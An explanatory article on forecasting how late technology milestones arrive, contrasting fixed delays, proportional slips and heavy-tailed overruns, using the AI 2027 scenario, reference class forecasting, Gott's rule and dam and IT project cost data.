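# Do technology milestones slip by fixed delays or by proportional factors?

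## What is the difference between a fixed delay, a proportional slip and a heavy tail?

Technology forecasts usually give a date, such as the year a fusion reactor will produce net power, the month a piece of software will ship, or the point at which an AI system will do some kind of work as well as a person. These dates are often wrong, and when forecasters are predicting their own work, the dates are more often too early than too late. Psychologists, engineers and statisticians have looked for ways to correct them since at least the 1970s. The right correction depends on the kind of miss. A fixed delay is the same length whether the forecast looked one year ahead or ten, while a proportional slip grows with the length of the forecast. In fields with a heavy tail, the typical miss is modest, but a few are so large that they outweigh all the rest.

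A small argument in autumn 2025 depended on this distinction. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research, came out on April 3, 2025. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, later graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In early October, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the scenario's predictions for August with actual results. The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. By September 29, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82% on the first and about 62% on a revised version of the second. The post concluded that progress was roughly one month behind the scenario.

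A commenter objected that August had been only about four months away when the scenario appeared, so late September meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. The post's author accepted the arithmetic and applied it to later events. If four months of predicted progress took five, the scenario's most dramatic events, predicted for January 2027, 21 months out, would come after about 26 months, in June. If the same evidence is read as "one month behind", they would come after 22 months, in February.

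### Fixed delay and proportional slip

The lead time is the time from the day someone makes a forecast to the date it predicts. The actual time runs from that same day to the day the milestone arrives. The overrun factor is the actual time divided by the lead time. A factor of 1 means the milestone arrived on time, 1.5 means it took 50% longer than forecast, and anything below 1 means it arrived early. For the August predictions, the lead time was about four months and the actual time about five, so the overrun factor was 1.25.

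If misses are fixed delays, every forecast is late by the same amount d:

actual time = lead time + d

If they are proportional slips, every forecast has the same overrun factor k:

actual time = k × lead time

A negative d, or a k below 1, describes milestones that come early. With d at 2 years and k at 1.5, the two models look like this:

| Lead time | Actual time, fixed delay | Overrun factor | Actual time, proportional slip | Overrun factor |
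|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 3.0 | 1.5 years | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 6 years | 1.5 | 6 years | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 12 years | 1.2 | 15 years | 1.5 |

The two models give the same date at a lead time of four years, and in general at d/(k − 1). At shorter lead times the fixed delay gives the later date, and at longer ones the proportional slip does. Either model can fit a single past miss exactly, so the fitted models always cross at that miss's lead time. The argument over AI 2027 had this problem. A four-month forecast that took five months fits a d of one month and a k of 1.25 equally well, and the second benchmark didn't help distinguish them because it had the same lead time as the first.

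The two models suggest different causes. A fixed delay points to a single event or error, such as a late start, a slow permit or a wrong idea of where things stood on day one. A planner who expects a fixed delay adds the same buffer to every date, trusts the nearest dates least, and can leave the rest of the schedule alone once the delay has happened. Proportional slip points to a cause that lasts throughout, such as a team or a field that moves more slowly than the plan assumed. The buffer then has to grow with the length of the plan, and the slip so far is evidence of how much later dates will slip. The post's author also worried that if progress speeds up once AI can help with the research, a small delay in reaching that threshold might compound, which neither formula captures.

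Factors taken from short forecasts are also unreliable, because a small ambiguity in the forecast date changes them a lot. September 29 was 179 days after the scenario's publication. If the forecast date is August 1, the lead time was 120 days and the overrun factor was 1.49. If it is August 31, as one participant in the thread preferred, the lead time was 150 days and the factor was 1.19. Multiplying 21 months by these factors gives 31 months and 25 months, respectively. The same ambiguity changes the fixed delay by only a month.

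The word "slower" can also mislead. A different commenter estimated that scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 2 points a month against a predicted 3, and called this 33% slower. That describes speed, so the pace multiplier (actual speed divided by predicted speed) is 0.67 and the overrun factor is 1.5, which turns 21 months into more than 31. The post's author also tried out "33% slower", but lengthened the time by a third and got 28 months.

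### When misses scatter

Real projects do not all slip by the same delay d or the same factor k, and their misses are skewed towards lateness. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) gives the simplest reason. A project cannot take less than zero time, but its duration has almost no upper limit. A transport project in Denver that finished 22 months early on a schedule of about seven years counts as a great success. The Sagrada Família in Barcelona, begun in 1883, was predicted in 2013 to need more than another decade. Delays also lead to further delays. The early ones in Barcelona left the church unfinished when a civil war began.

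When the causes of delay or speedup multiply, project durations are skewed toward long overruns. Suppose ten independent causes are each equally likely to multiply a project's length by 1.2 or divide it by 1.2. A project planned for ten months could then take anywhere from 1.6 to 62 months. The median project would finish on time, but the mean duration would be 11.8 months.

Multiply enough random factors together and the result approaches a log-normal distribution, one whose logarithm follows the bell curve. The reason, as set out by Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, is that the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent random numbers tend towards the bell curve. Gibert (2024), in *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, gives the formula for the average:

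mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For the ten causes above, σ is about 0.58, and the formula gives the same 18% gap between average and median. When σ is 1, the gap is 65%.

A planner who asks how late a task will be can therefore get several correct answers. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a thousand drives to work, with a most likely time of 30 minutes, a median of 37 and a mean of 40. Someone who wants to be 90% sure of arriving on time has to allow 55 minutes. The median suits a single forecast that should be equally likely to be too high or too low, a high percentile suits a commitment, and only the mean gives the right total for many tasks.

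A power law has a heavier tail still:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

X is the overrun factor, m is the smallest value at which the law holds, and α is the tail exponent, which sets how fast extreme misses thin out. Doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter when α is 2, but only to half when α is 1. The mean is m × α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and there is no finite mean when α is 1 or below. (Newman uses an exponent one higher than α, so his threshold is 2.) Any actual list of projects still has an average, but Newman points out that it can vary enormously from one list to the next, depending on whether the list includes an extreme overrun, so it tells a planner little about the next batch.

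A log-normal and a power law are easy to confuse. If they have the same median, with σ = 1 for the log-normal and α = 1 for the power law, the chance of exceeding twice the median is 24% for the log-normal and 25% for the power law. At ten times the median it is 1% against 5%, and at a hundred times it is two in a million against one in 200. A planner with data on a few dozen past projects would struggle to tell which distribution produced them. Newman warns that a wide log-normal can pass for a power law over several orders of magnitude, and adds that multiplying random factors yields a true power law if something stops the product from falling below a floor, so compounding causes can produce either distribution.

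Under a power law, the chance that a project's overrun factor will double again stays the same however late the project already is. With α at 2, a project that has taken three times its planned duration will on average end up taking six times. A percentage buffer does not help much against overruns like this. Splitting the work into stages, or deciding in advance when to give up, limits the damage in a way that a better estimate cannot.

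A heavy tail can occur alongside either a fixed delay or a proportional slip, because d and k describe how the typical miss changes with lead time, while the tail describes how far individual misses stray from the typical one. A field could easily have the same median overrun factor at every lead time, with log-normal scatter around it.

### Reference classes and the planning fallacy

To estimate d, k or σ, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to serve as a forecast. The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. They wanted to explain why people keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after long experience of running late. They called this the planning fallacy. Buehler (1994) pointed to the Channel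 Tunnel, whose builders had predicted trains from London to Paris by June 1993 for £4.9 billion. By the time he wrote, the opening had moved to May 1994 and the expected cost had risen to at least £10 billion.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to an "internal approach", in which planners focus on the parts of the project at hand. A building finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each disruption is unlikely, but if ten independent disruptions each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. They argued that adding a slippage factor rarely fixes this because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original. They recommended asking how long similar projects usually take instead of how the plan might fail.

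Planners took up the method decades later, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Flyvbjerg (2006) recommends it in *From Nobel Prize to project management* because it works directly from outcomes and so bypasses the planner's biases. Choosing the class still takes judgment. A broad class provides plenty of data, but its cases may have little in common, and narrowing it to close matches leaves few cases. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still list the method's validity and limits among the open questions in *Reference class forecasting*.

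Kahneman and Tversky also advised comparing unlike projects by percentage overrun, since two technologies may have nothing in common except how realistic their planners were. This is good advice for costs, but applying it to schedules assumes that slip is proportional. If the true slip is a fixed two years, a class of ten-year projects will show a 20% overrun, and a planner who applies that percentage to a one-year project will allow about ten weeks for a two-year delay.

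A forecaster can combine a reference class with what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average and moving towards the expert's own estimate by a fraction equal to the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If the class overruns by 50% on average, the expert expects 10% and the correlation is 0.25, the corrected figure is 40%. They acknowledged that no one had systematically tested the procedure. It also requires a suitable class with a finite average, which a power law with α at or below 1 does not have. They gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a question with almost no useful class.

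### Forecasts, targets, promises and scenarios

An overrun factor is meaningful only if the original date was a forecast. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, and a goal as what someone would like to happen. People seldom state which of the two a date is. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers what they had meant by a time estimate they had just given, 37% said the time if nothing went wrong, 27% the most likely time, 5% the median and 9% a time they were very likely to stay within, while 22% did not know. A record of such estimates would show overruns even if every developer had judged the work perfectly.

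The person making a promise may also gain from a wrong date. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg blames inaccurate forecasts on both honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation. Promises also change the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that paid project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates. The next year, accuracy improved greatly but productivity fell, because the leaders had padded their estimates and then filled the time. An overrun factor close to 1 can therefore come from padded estimates as well as from good forecasting.

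A scenario describes one path in detail, and its author may think that path likely without expecting its dates to hold. In the thread about the October post, one of AI 2027's authors said that the scenario was faster than their median forecast but close to most of their modes, meaning the single most likely year for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Other commenters thought that a story built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step would run too fast anyway. A step can lose much more time by going worse than expected than it can save by going better.

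In the example of drives to work, 200 trips at the most likely time of 30 minutes add up to 6,000 minutes, but the realistic total is about 8,000, a third more. The shortfall grows with the number of trips. If a longer scenario has more steps, a forecast that adds up the most likely time for each step will slip in proportion to the scenario's length, even if no one misjudged any single step.

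## How can past forecasts show which kind of slip occurred?

One missed date fits a fixed delay and a proportional slip equally well, so telling them apart requires many forecasts with different lead times. If the milestones have since arrived, a forecaster can compare the predicted lead times with the time each milestone actually took and count the extreme cases. If people have repeatedly predicted a milestone that still hasn't arrived, the evidence is how far away they put it each time. Both kinds of record are easy to misread, and several common mistakes make a proportional slip look exactly like a fixed delay.

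### Fitting a line to finished forecasts

For forecasts whose milestones have arrived, the usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log(actual time) = a + b × log(lead time)

In this form, a proportional slip is log(actual time) = log(k) + log(lead time), where k is the overrun factor, so the slope b is 1 and a is log(k). A fixed delay d gives an overrun factor of 1 + d/lead time, which shrinks towards 1 as lead times grow, so b is below 1.

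Suppose five forecasts looked 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ahead. If k is 1.5, the milestones take 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 years, and b is exactly 1. If d is two years, they take 3, 4, 6, 10 and 18 years, and the best-fitting line has a b of 0.65. The points for a fixed delay lie on a curve, so the line runs below them at both ends and above them in the middle. The line is also unreliable for longer forecasts. For a 30-year forecast, it gives about 25 years, when the true answer is 32.

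Milestones in a field can slip by both a fixed delay, d, and a proportional factor, k, for example if every project loses a year to permits and then runs slowly. The overrun factor, which is the actual time divided by the forecast lead time, is then k + d/lead time. Two groups of forecasts with different lead times are enough to solve for k and d. If two-year forecasts have typically taken twice their lead time and ten-year forecasts 1.4 times, then k + d/2 = 2 and k + d/10 = 1.4, so d is 1.5 years and k is 1.25.

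The number of forecasts this takes depends heavily on how widely their lead times vary. Suppose overrun factors scatter with a σ of 0.58, as they did for the project with ten independent causes of delay. If lead times range evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from one year to ten, about 20 finished forecasts will put the slope expected from a fixed two-year delay two standard errors below 1. If lead times range only from five years to ten, it takes nearly 700.

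### Sorting by estimated or actual size

Noisy forecasts can also produce a slope below 1, even in a field with no typical slip at all. Imagine nine projects. Three really take 10 months, three take 20 and three take 40. In each group, the planners estimate one project at half its true length, one correctly and one at double. Sorted by estimate, the overrun factors look like this:

| Estimated length | Average overrun factor |
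|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.0 |
| 10 months | 1.5 |
| 20 months | 1.17 |
| 40 months | 0.75 |
| 80 months | 0.5 |

The planners made the same errors at every true project length. But the log-log fit gives b = 0.5, and projects forecast to be short seem to overrun badly while those forecast to be long seem to finish early. This is because very low estimates are more likely to be underestimates, and very high ones are more likely to be overestimates.

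The pattern reverses if the estimates are sound and the work itself is unpredictable. Suppose projects are planned for 10, 20 and 40 months, and in each group one takes half its planned time, one takes exactly the planned time and one takes double. The average overrun factor is then the same for every planned length, but when the projects are sorted by actual length, it rises from 0.5 for the project that took 5 months to 2 for the one that took 80.

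Real studies show the same reversal. *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) reports that studies measuring project size by actual cost found larger percentage overruns on larger projects, while studies measuring it by estimated cost found smaller overruns on larger projects, or no difference. The paper attributes part of this to the imperfect correlation between estimated and actual cost, and concludes that the observational studies give no reliable evidence that size causes bias. Jørgensen and his colleagues put more trust in controlled experiments, which suggest that people underestimate larger tasks more, but those experiments covered only small tasks.

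Software researchers have had a similar problem fitting the formula effort = a × size^b. Over 40 years, their estimates of b have ranged from 0.6 to 1.5, according to *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted*, a 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code. They therefore disagree about whether large projects are more or less efficient than small ones. In *Interpretation Problems Related to the Use of Regression Models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham argue that much of this disagreement comes from violating the assumptions behind the regressions, for example when choosing whether to predict size from effort or effort from size.

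A forecaster correcting a new date knows the lead time but not the actual time, so the useful regression predicts actual times from lead times. Its slope is the right one to use when correcting the next forecast from the same source, whatever caused the slope. In the table above, a planner who hears an estimate of 80 months should halve it. But the slope alone can't show that the field has a fixed delay. Long forecasts help because a fixed delay brings overrun factors down towards 1 but not below it, while noisy forecasting makes the milestones with the longest forecasts arrive early.

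### Counting the extreme cases

To check for a heavy tail, a forecaster can fit a log-normal to the middle of the data and then count how many cases lie far beyond it. Say a record holds 200 finished projects with a median overrun factor of 1.2, and a quarter of them exceed 1.8. On a bell curve, the upper quartile sits 0.67 standard deviations above the median, so σ = ln(1.8/1.2)/0.67, or about 0.6. A power law with an α of 2 that starts from the same upper quartile gives very different numbers of disasters:

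| Overrun factor | Expected cases in 200, log-normal | Expected cases in 200, power law |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Above 12 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

One project above 6 would not be enough to rule out this log-normal, but five would be hard to explain with it, and a single project above 12 would be even harder.

The exponent itself comes from a simple formula, which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend over the older habit of drawing a line through a histogram:

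α = n / Σ ln(x/m)

Here m is the cutoff at which the power law begins, n is the number of cases above it, and the sum runs over those cases. Clauset and his co-authors use an exponent one higher. The standard error is roughly α/√n. With a cutoff of 2 and five projects at 2.2, 2.6, 3, 4.5 and 10, α is 1.6 with a standard error of 0.7. Without the project at 10, α rises to 2.5 and the implied average for the tail falls from 5.5 to 3.3.

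Small samples can't separate a power law from a log-normal. Clauset and colleagues drew artificial samples from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential. At 100 cases or fewer, all three passed their test for a power law, and all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot, which people often take as proof of a power law. In a test they had designed to be hard, they needed about 1,000 cases in the tail alone to accurately place the cutoff where the tail begins. Among 24 real data sets, including wars, blackouts and book sales, they could rule out the log-normal for only one.

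Records of technology forecasts rarely have hundreds of cases, let alone a thousand in the tail, but IT projects are an exception. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) collected estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them and applied the procedure of Clauset and his co-authors. The tests did not reject a power law (p = 0.18 and 0.27) but did reject a log-normal (p = 0.02 and 0.03), and a direct comparison favoured the power law. Even with that many projects, the cutoff remained uncertain. Across resamples of the data, it averaged 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the number of projects in the tail averaged 791 with a standard deviation of 485. The tests also did not reject a power law for schedules, based on 962 projects.

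They also checked whether the tail came from mixing different kinds of projects. A mix of bell curves with the same average but different spreads can look like a power law, so a record that combines careful and careless teams may have a heavy tail that neither group has alone. The tail remained when they split the projects by size and by type. A forecaster who builds a reference class from several fields should make the same check.

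### Repeated forecasts of one milestone

Many of the most interesting milestones have not happened yet, so they have no actual times to compare, but they may have decades of forecasts. For each milestone, a forecaster can plot the predicted number of years remaining against the year of the forecast. If the milestone is on schedule, the predicted wait shrinks by one year each year, so the slope is −1. A slope of 0 means the milestone stays the same number of years away, and a positive slope means it is receding.

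A steady slope between −1 and 0 has a precise meaning. Suppose the first forecast put the milestone R years away, and the remaining time has since fallen by s years per year. After t years, forecasters say that R − s × t years remain. That reaches zero when t = R/s, so if the trend holds, the milestone arrives after R/s years instead of R, and

overrun factor = (R/s) / R = 1/s

The same is true of every later forecast on the line. At time t, the forecast is R − s × t years and the true wait is R/s − t years, which is the forecast divided by s. During a proportional slip, the forecasts therefore fall along a line of slope −s, with k = 1/s.

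Suppose forecasters put a milestone 30 years away in 2000, 24 years away in 2010 and 18 years away in 2020. The forecast wait shrinks by 0.6 years per calendar year, so the slope is −0.6 and the overrun factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The line reaches zero in 2050, 20 years later than the 2000 forecast and 12 years later than the 2020 forecast. A slope steeper than −1 means the milestone arrives earlier than forecast. If the wait shrinks by two years for every year that passes, the overrun factor is 0.5, and the forecast date should be moved earlier.

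A fixed delay is harder to detect on this plot. If every forecast is d years too early, the predicted remaining time still falls by one year per year, so the milestone seems to be on schedule until the predicted date passes without it. A one-off setback appears as a single jump of d years, after which the line falls at its old slope.

The 1/s rule becomes more sensitive to errors in s as the slope flattens. If s is 0.6 give or take 0.2, the overrun factor lies between 1.25 and 2.5. If s is 0.2 give or take 0.2, it lies between 2.5 and infinity. The rule also assumes that the trend will hold, so if the slope has steepened recently, a long-run average can be too pessimistic. And because different people usually make the forecasts, the line can bend when the mix of forecasters changes, even if no one has changed their mind.

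Some authors plot the predicted year instead of the years remaining, as *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) does for fusion power. This adds 1 to every slope, so a milestone on schedule gives a flat line and one that is always 30 years away gives a slope of 1. The trend in the example above would have a slope of 0.4, because the predicted date gets four years later every decade.

### What a missed date implies

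When a milestone misses its forecast date, the expected remaining wait depends on the probability distribution of its arrival time. In the simplest case, the chance of arrival is the same every year. Radioactive decay works this way: an atom's expected remaining life is the same however long it has already lasted. If a milestone arrives at a steady rate of 4% a year, the average wait is 25 years today and will still be 25 years in 2050 if the milestone hasn't arrived by then, so an honest forecaster would say "25 years away" each time.

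Under a power law, the remaining time grows. If t₀ years have already passed, the chance that the wait lasts beyond a total of t years is (t₀/t)^α. Setting this to one half gives

median remaining time = t₀ × (2^(1/α) − 1)

The average remaining time is t₀/(α − 1). Cook's *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* applies this formula to late projects. The table compares this with the constant-chance case.

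| Years elapsed | Constant 4% rate: median (average) left | α = 2: median (average) left | α = 1: median (average) left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 (25) | 4 (10) | 10 (no finite average) |
| 20 | 17 (25) | 8 (20) | 20 (no finite average) |
| 40 | 17 (25) | 17 (40) | 40 (no finite average) |

When α is 1, the median remaining time always equals the time already elapsed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name for this pattern to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who called it Lindy's Law after an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers. People use the term sometimes for the average and sometimes for the median. Ord notes that the two versions conflict, since the average remaining time equals the elapsed time only when α is 2.

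Not knowing an event's rate is enough to produce this result, even if the event doesn't follow a power law. Ord considers an event with a constant but unknown chance of happening, where every rate between zero and some maximum seems equally likely at the start. Each year without the event is evidence against the high rates, so the estimated chance falls, and in the long run the median remaining time approaches the time elapsed. Laplace made an early version of this argument in 1814. He put the chance of success on the next try, after n failures, at 1/(n + 2). If a milestone could have come in any of the past ten years but didn't, its chance of coming next year is 1 in 12. After 30 years it is 1 in 32.

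The effect persists even if steady technical progress raises the true chance over time, so long as the chance rises no faster than a power of the elapsed time and its scale is uncertain. It fades if the forecaster is sure that the rate is above some minimum. Someone certain that a milestone has at least a 2% annual rate should never give a median remaining wait of more than about 35 years, however much time has already passed.

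### Drifting later without being biased

A forecaster can therefore push a date back repeatedly without having reasoned badly. Suppose someone thinks a milestone is equally likely to have an arrival rate of 20% a year, for an average wait of five years, or 2% a year, for an average wait of 50. The median forecast is 9 years. If ten years pass and the milestone doesn't arrive, the faster rate has only a 14% chance of being right, and the median remaining time is 27 years. This looks terrible on the years-remaining plot, because the forecast has risen from 9 years to 27 over a decade.

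But at the start there was a 52% chance that the milestone would arrive within those ten years, in which case nobody would have made the second forecast. Milestones that arrive in the first decade take 3.7 years on average, and the other 48% average 53.6 years, counted from the first forecast. The weighted average is 27.5 years, the same as the forecaster's average on the first day. The expected date moved later only because the milestone had not arrived, and it would have moved much earlier if it had.

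A biased forecaster's dates are too early on average across all milestones, including those that came quickly. To check for bias, we can count how many milestones in a large set arrived by the forecaster's median dates. If the forecaster is unbiased, about half will have. If only a fifth have, the forecaster is probably biased. Overdue milestones alone can't show bias, however many there are, because about half of an unbiased forecaster's milestones also arrive after their median dates.

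The width of the original forecast matters too. The person in the example said 9 years but gave the milestone a 41% chance of taking more than ten years from a slow start, and would have had to include that possibility if asked for a range. Someone who said "nine years, give or take two" and later said 27 was at least overconfident.

The distribution of outcomes in a reference class also determines how to move a date that has already passed. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) calculated the best guess for a total given only the amount so far. For quantities that cluster around a typical value, such as human life spans, the best guess stays near the average until the elapsed time gets close to it, then runs slightly ahead of the elapsed time. For quantities with a power-law distribution, such as a film's box-office takings, the best guess is a multiple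 of the amount so far, about 1.5 times for films. For skewed distributions with thinner tails, such as the time members serve in the US House of Representatives, it is the amount so far plus a constant. When they put such questions to about 350 undergraduates, the typical answers were close to these guesses in most cases. A planner with an overdue project can use the same logic, adding a constant or multiplying depending on the distribution of how long finished projects of that type took.

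### Gott's rule

Gott, an astrophysicist, proposed a rule that needs no reference class. If someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life, so it has the same chance of lasting at least as long again. The chance that the remaining time is at least Y times the elapsed time is 1/(1 + Y), which is the same as a power law with an α of 1. Gott first used the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He later applied a 95% range to the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993, and the range was correct for about 94.5% of them.

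*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that these successes don't justify using the rule on a single case. The rule holds for a large group chosen without regard to age, since about half of its members will be in the first half of their lives. Once someone knows the age of a particular thing, the prediction also depends on everything else they know about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favour, that each of the six dogs over ten years old would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

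His second example is closer to a technology milestone. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that each team has an equal chance every year gives 26%. They won in 2005. One win doesn't show which estimate was better, but the long wait was weak evidence about the current players, and a forecaster who knew how often rosters change would have had good reason to give it little weight.

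Caves concludes that the rule is the best choice only when one can't identify any relevant time scale. Ord is more sympathetic and treats it as a reasonable starting estimate when one knows little beyond the elapsed time. For most technologies a forecaster knows more, such as how long it takes to build a test plant or how quickly a benchmark score has been rising. The rule also needs a starting date, which may not be obvious for a technology. Counting from the first theoretical proposal might give a median wait three times as long as counting from the first serious funding.

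### Records that mislead

The most damaging mistake is to drop forecasts whose milestones haven't arrived. Suppose ten people made five-year forecasts ten years ago. Six milestones have arrived, with overrun factors of 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and four have not. The median of the six is 1.3. But the other four already have overrun factors of at least 2, so the median of all ten is 1.7, no matter when those four arrive. The average of all ten has no upper limit until they do.

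Dropping unresolved forecasts can also make a proportional slip look like a fixed delay. Suppose forecasts made ten years ago had lead times of two, five and eight years, and each group has overrun factors of 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4 in equal shares. The true average is 1.5 at every lead time. All the two-year milestones have been reached, so their observed average is also 1.5. Among the five-year forecasts, those with a factor of 2.4 need 12 years and are still open, which leaves an average of 1.2. Among the eight-year forecasts, only those with factors of 0.8 and 1.2 have finished, and their average is 1. The overrun factor seems to shrink as lead times grow, as it would with a fixed delay. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with incomplete waits, avoids this by treating the time elapsed on each open forecast as a minimum for its total wait.

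Abandoned projects also drop out of the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on terminated IT projects because organisations seldom track their final performance. Only 29 of the 367 firms they contacted agreed to share data. The researchers expect that the missing projects did worse than those they studied.

Famous failures show that large overruns happen, but not how often, because people remember these projects for going wrong. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* uses the Sydney Opera House as an iconic case. Construction began in 1959 with completion expected in 1963, but the building opened in 1973, for an overrun factor of about 3.5. Any tail exponent calculated from a list of such cases would mostly reflect how the list was chosen. Old technology predictions have the same problem, since writers like to quote the ones that look silly now. The remedy is to fix the rule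 for inclusion before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every forecast in a given survey or every project a given agency approved.

Measuring a project only against a revised schedule leaves out earlier slips. Suppose a project planned for four years gets a new schedule after three years, with three more years to run. If it finishes after 3.3 more years, its overrun factor is 1.1 against the new plan and almost 1.6 against the original. The same applies to costs. The estimate for the Sydney Opera House rose from 7.2 million to 9.76 million Australian dollars early in the project, so a comparison that starts from the later figure misses a 36% increase. Both the original and revised schedules are real forecasts, and a record can include both as long as each keeps its own date and lead time.

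**Moving definitions.** A milestone such as "fusion power" can mean a demonstration plant or a commercial one. Suppose forecasters have always said that a demonstration plant is 20 years away and a commercial plant 40. If writers mostly discuss commercial plants in the first year of a 40-year record and demonstration plants in the last, the average wait falls from 40 years to 20. The slope is −0.5, which implies an overrun factor of 2 and an arrival date 40 years after the last forecast, even though neither milestone has come closer. The opposite distortion occurs if people make the definition stricter each time a system meets it. The forecaster therefore has to plot each definition separately, even when that leaves few points on each line.

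## How late do large construction projects run?

Large construction projects are easier to score than most technology forecasts. A dam or railway usually has a dated decision to build and planned and actual opening dates, and people rarely dispute whether it has opened. Flyvbjerg has collected such records for decades. In *Introduction* (2017), the first chapter of a handbook on projects costing a billion dollars or more, he sums them up as an "iron law": "Over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again."

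Most of the numbers behind that law, including nearly all the published tail exponents, are about budgets. Forecasting dates requires the schedule figures, which look different.

### Late dams and expensive dams

*Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) compared the planned and actual time from approval to full commercial operation for 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007 in 65 countries. Eight in ten were late. The median dam took 27% longer than planned, and the average dam took 44% longer, or 2.3 years.

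Delays and cost overruns differ even more at the extremes. According to the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which covers a similar set of hydroelectric dams, the dam with the worst delay took five times as long as planned, while the one with the worst cost overrun cost 52 times its budget. A dam was more likely to have either a large delay or a large cost overrun than both.

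These figures allow a rough test of whether schedule overruns have a heavy tail. Ansar and colleagues found that planners would have had to allow 66% more time to be 80% sure of finishing on schedule. A log-normal distribution with a median overrun factor of 1.27 and an 80th percentile of 1.66 has a σ of about 0.32. Under that distribution, there is about a 1 in 500 chance that even one of the 249 dams in the Muskrat Falls data would take five times as long as planned, so the schedule tail is probably heavier than log-normal. A power law starting at the 80th percentile would produce about one such dam if its tail exponent α were 3.5. The same calculation for costs gives an α of about 1.2.

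One extreme dam is weak evidence for a tail exponent, but the difference between 3.5 and 1.2 is large. An average overrun is useful at an exponent of 3.5, but a single project can dominate it at 1.2. The schedule tail may still be heavier than it looks, because both datasets leave out unfinished dams.

### Tail exponents for 23 types of project

The best-known comparison of project types is also about cost. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) sets IT projects against 22 other types. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reports that IT was the only type with a tail exponent at or below 1, the level at which there is no finite average. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, give averages for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They divide each project's actual cost by the estimate at the final decision to invest, with inflation removed.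 These are some of their results:

| Project type | Projects | Actual cost ÷ estimated cost, average | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 1.36 | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
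| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

They then put the 23 types into two groups. Solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines, which consist of repeated, largely factory-made units, together had an α of 2.63. The other 19 types together had an α of 0.97. That second figure is a poor guide to tunnels or dams, because IT projects make up just over half of the group and the 2025 comparison found no other type with an exponent that low. Some difference between the groups was bound to appear, because the researchers grouped the types after ranking the table, and the first group contains the four types with the smallest average overruns.

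The database includes schedules, but these exponents come from costs alone, so 0.97 is not evidence that construction dates have no meaningful average.

### Turning past projects into a schedule allowance

Officials use records like these in reference class forecasting, a method that grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's advice. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) describes how Hong Kong's government tried the method on its road projects.

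For the reference class, they took the 25 most recently completed roadworks that had cost more than HK$100 million and dropped those begun before 1993, when the government changed the way it estimated risk. For each remaining project, they compared actual time with planned time, both counted from the same stage of approval, and did the same for cost. They then calculated the percentage overrun that any given share of these projects had stayed within. A planner who wants 80% certainty for a new road adds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within. Organisations typically choose 50% for a large portfolio, in which some projects can offset others, and 80% for a single project.

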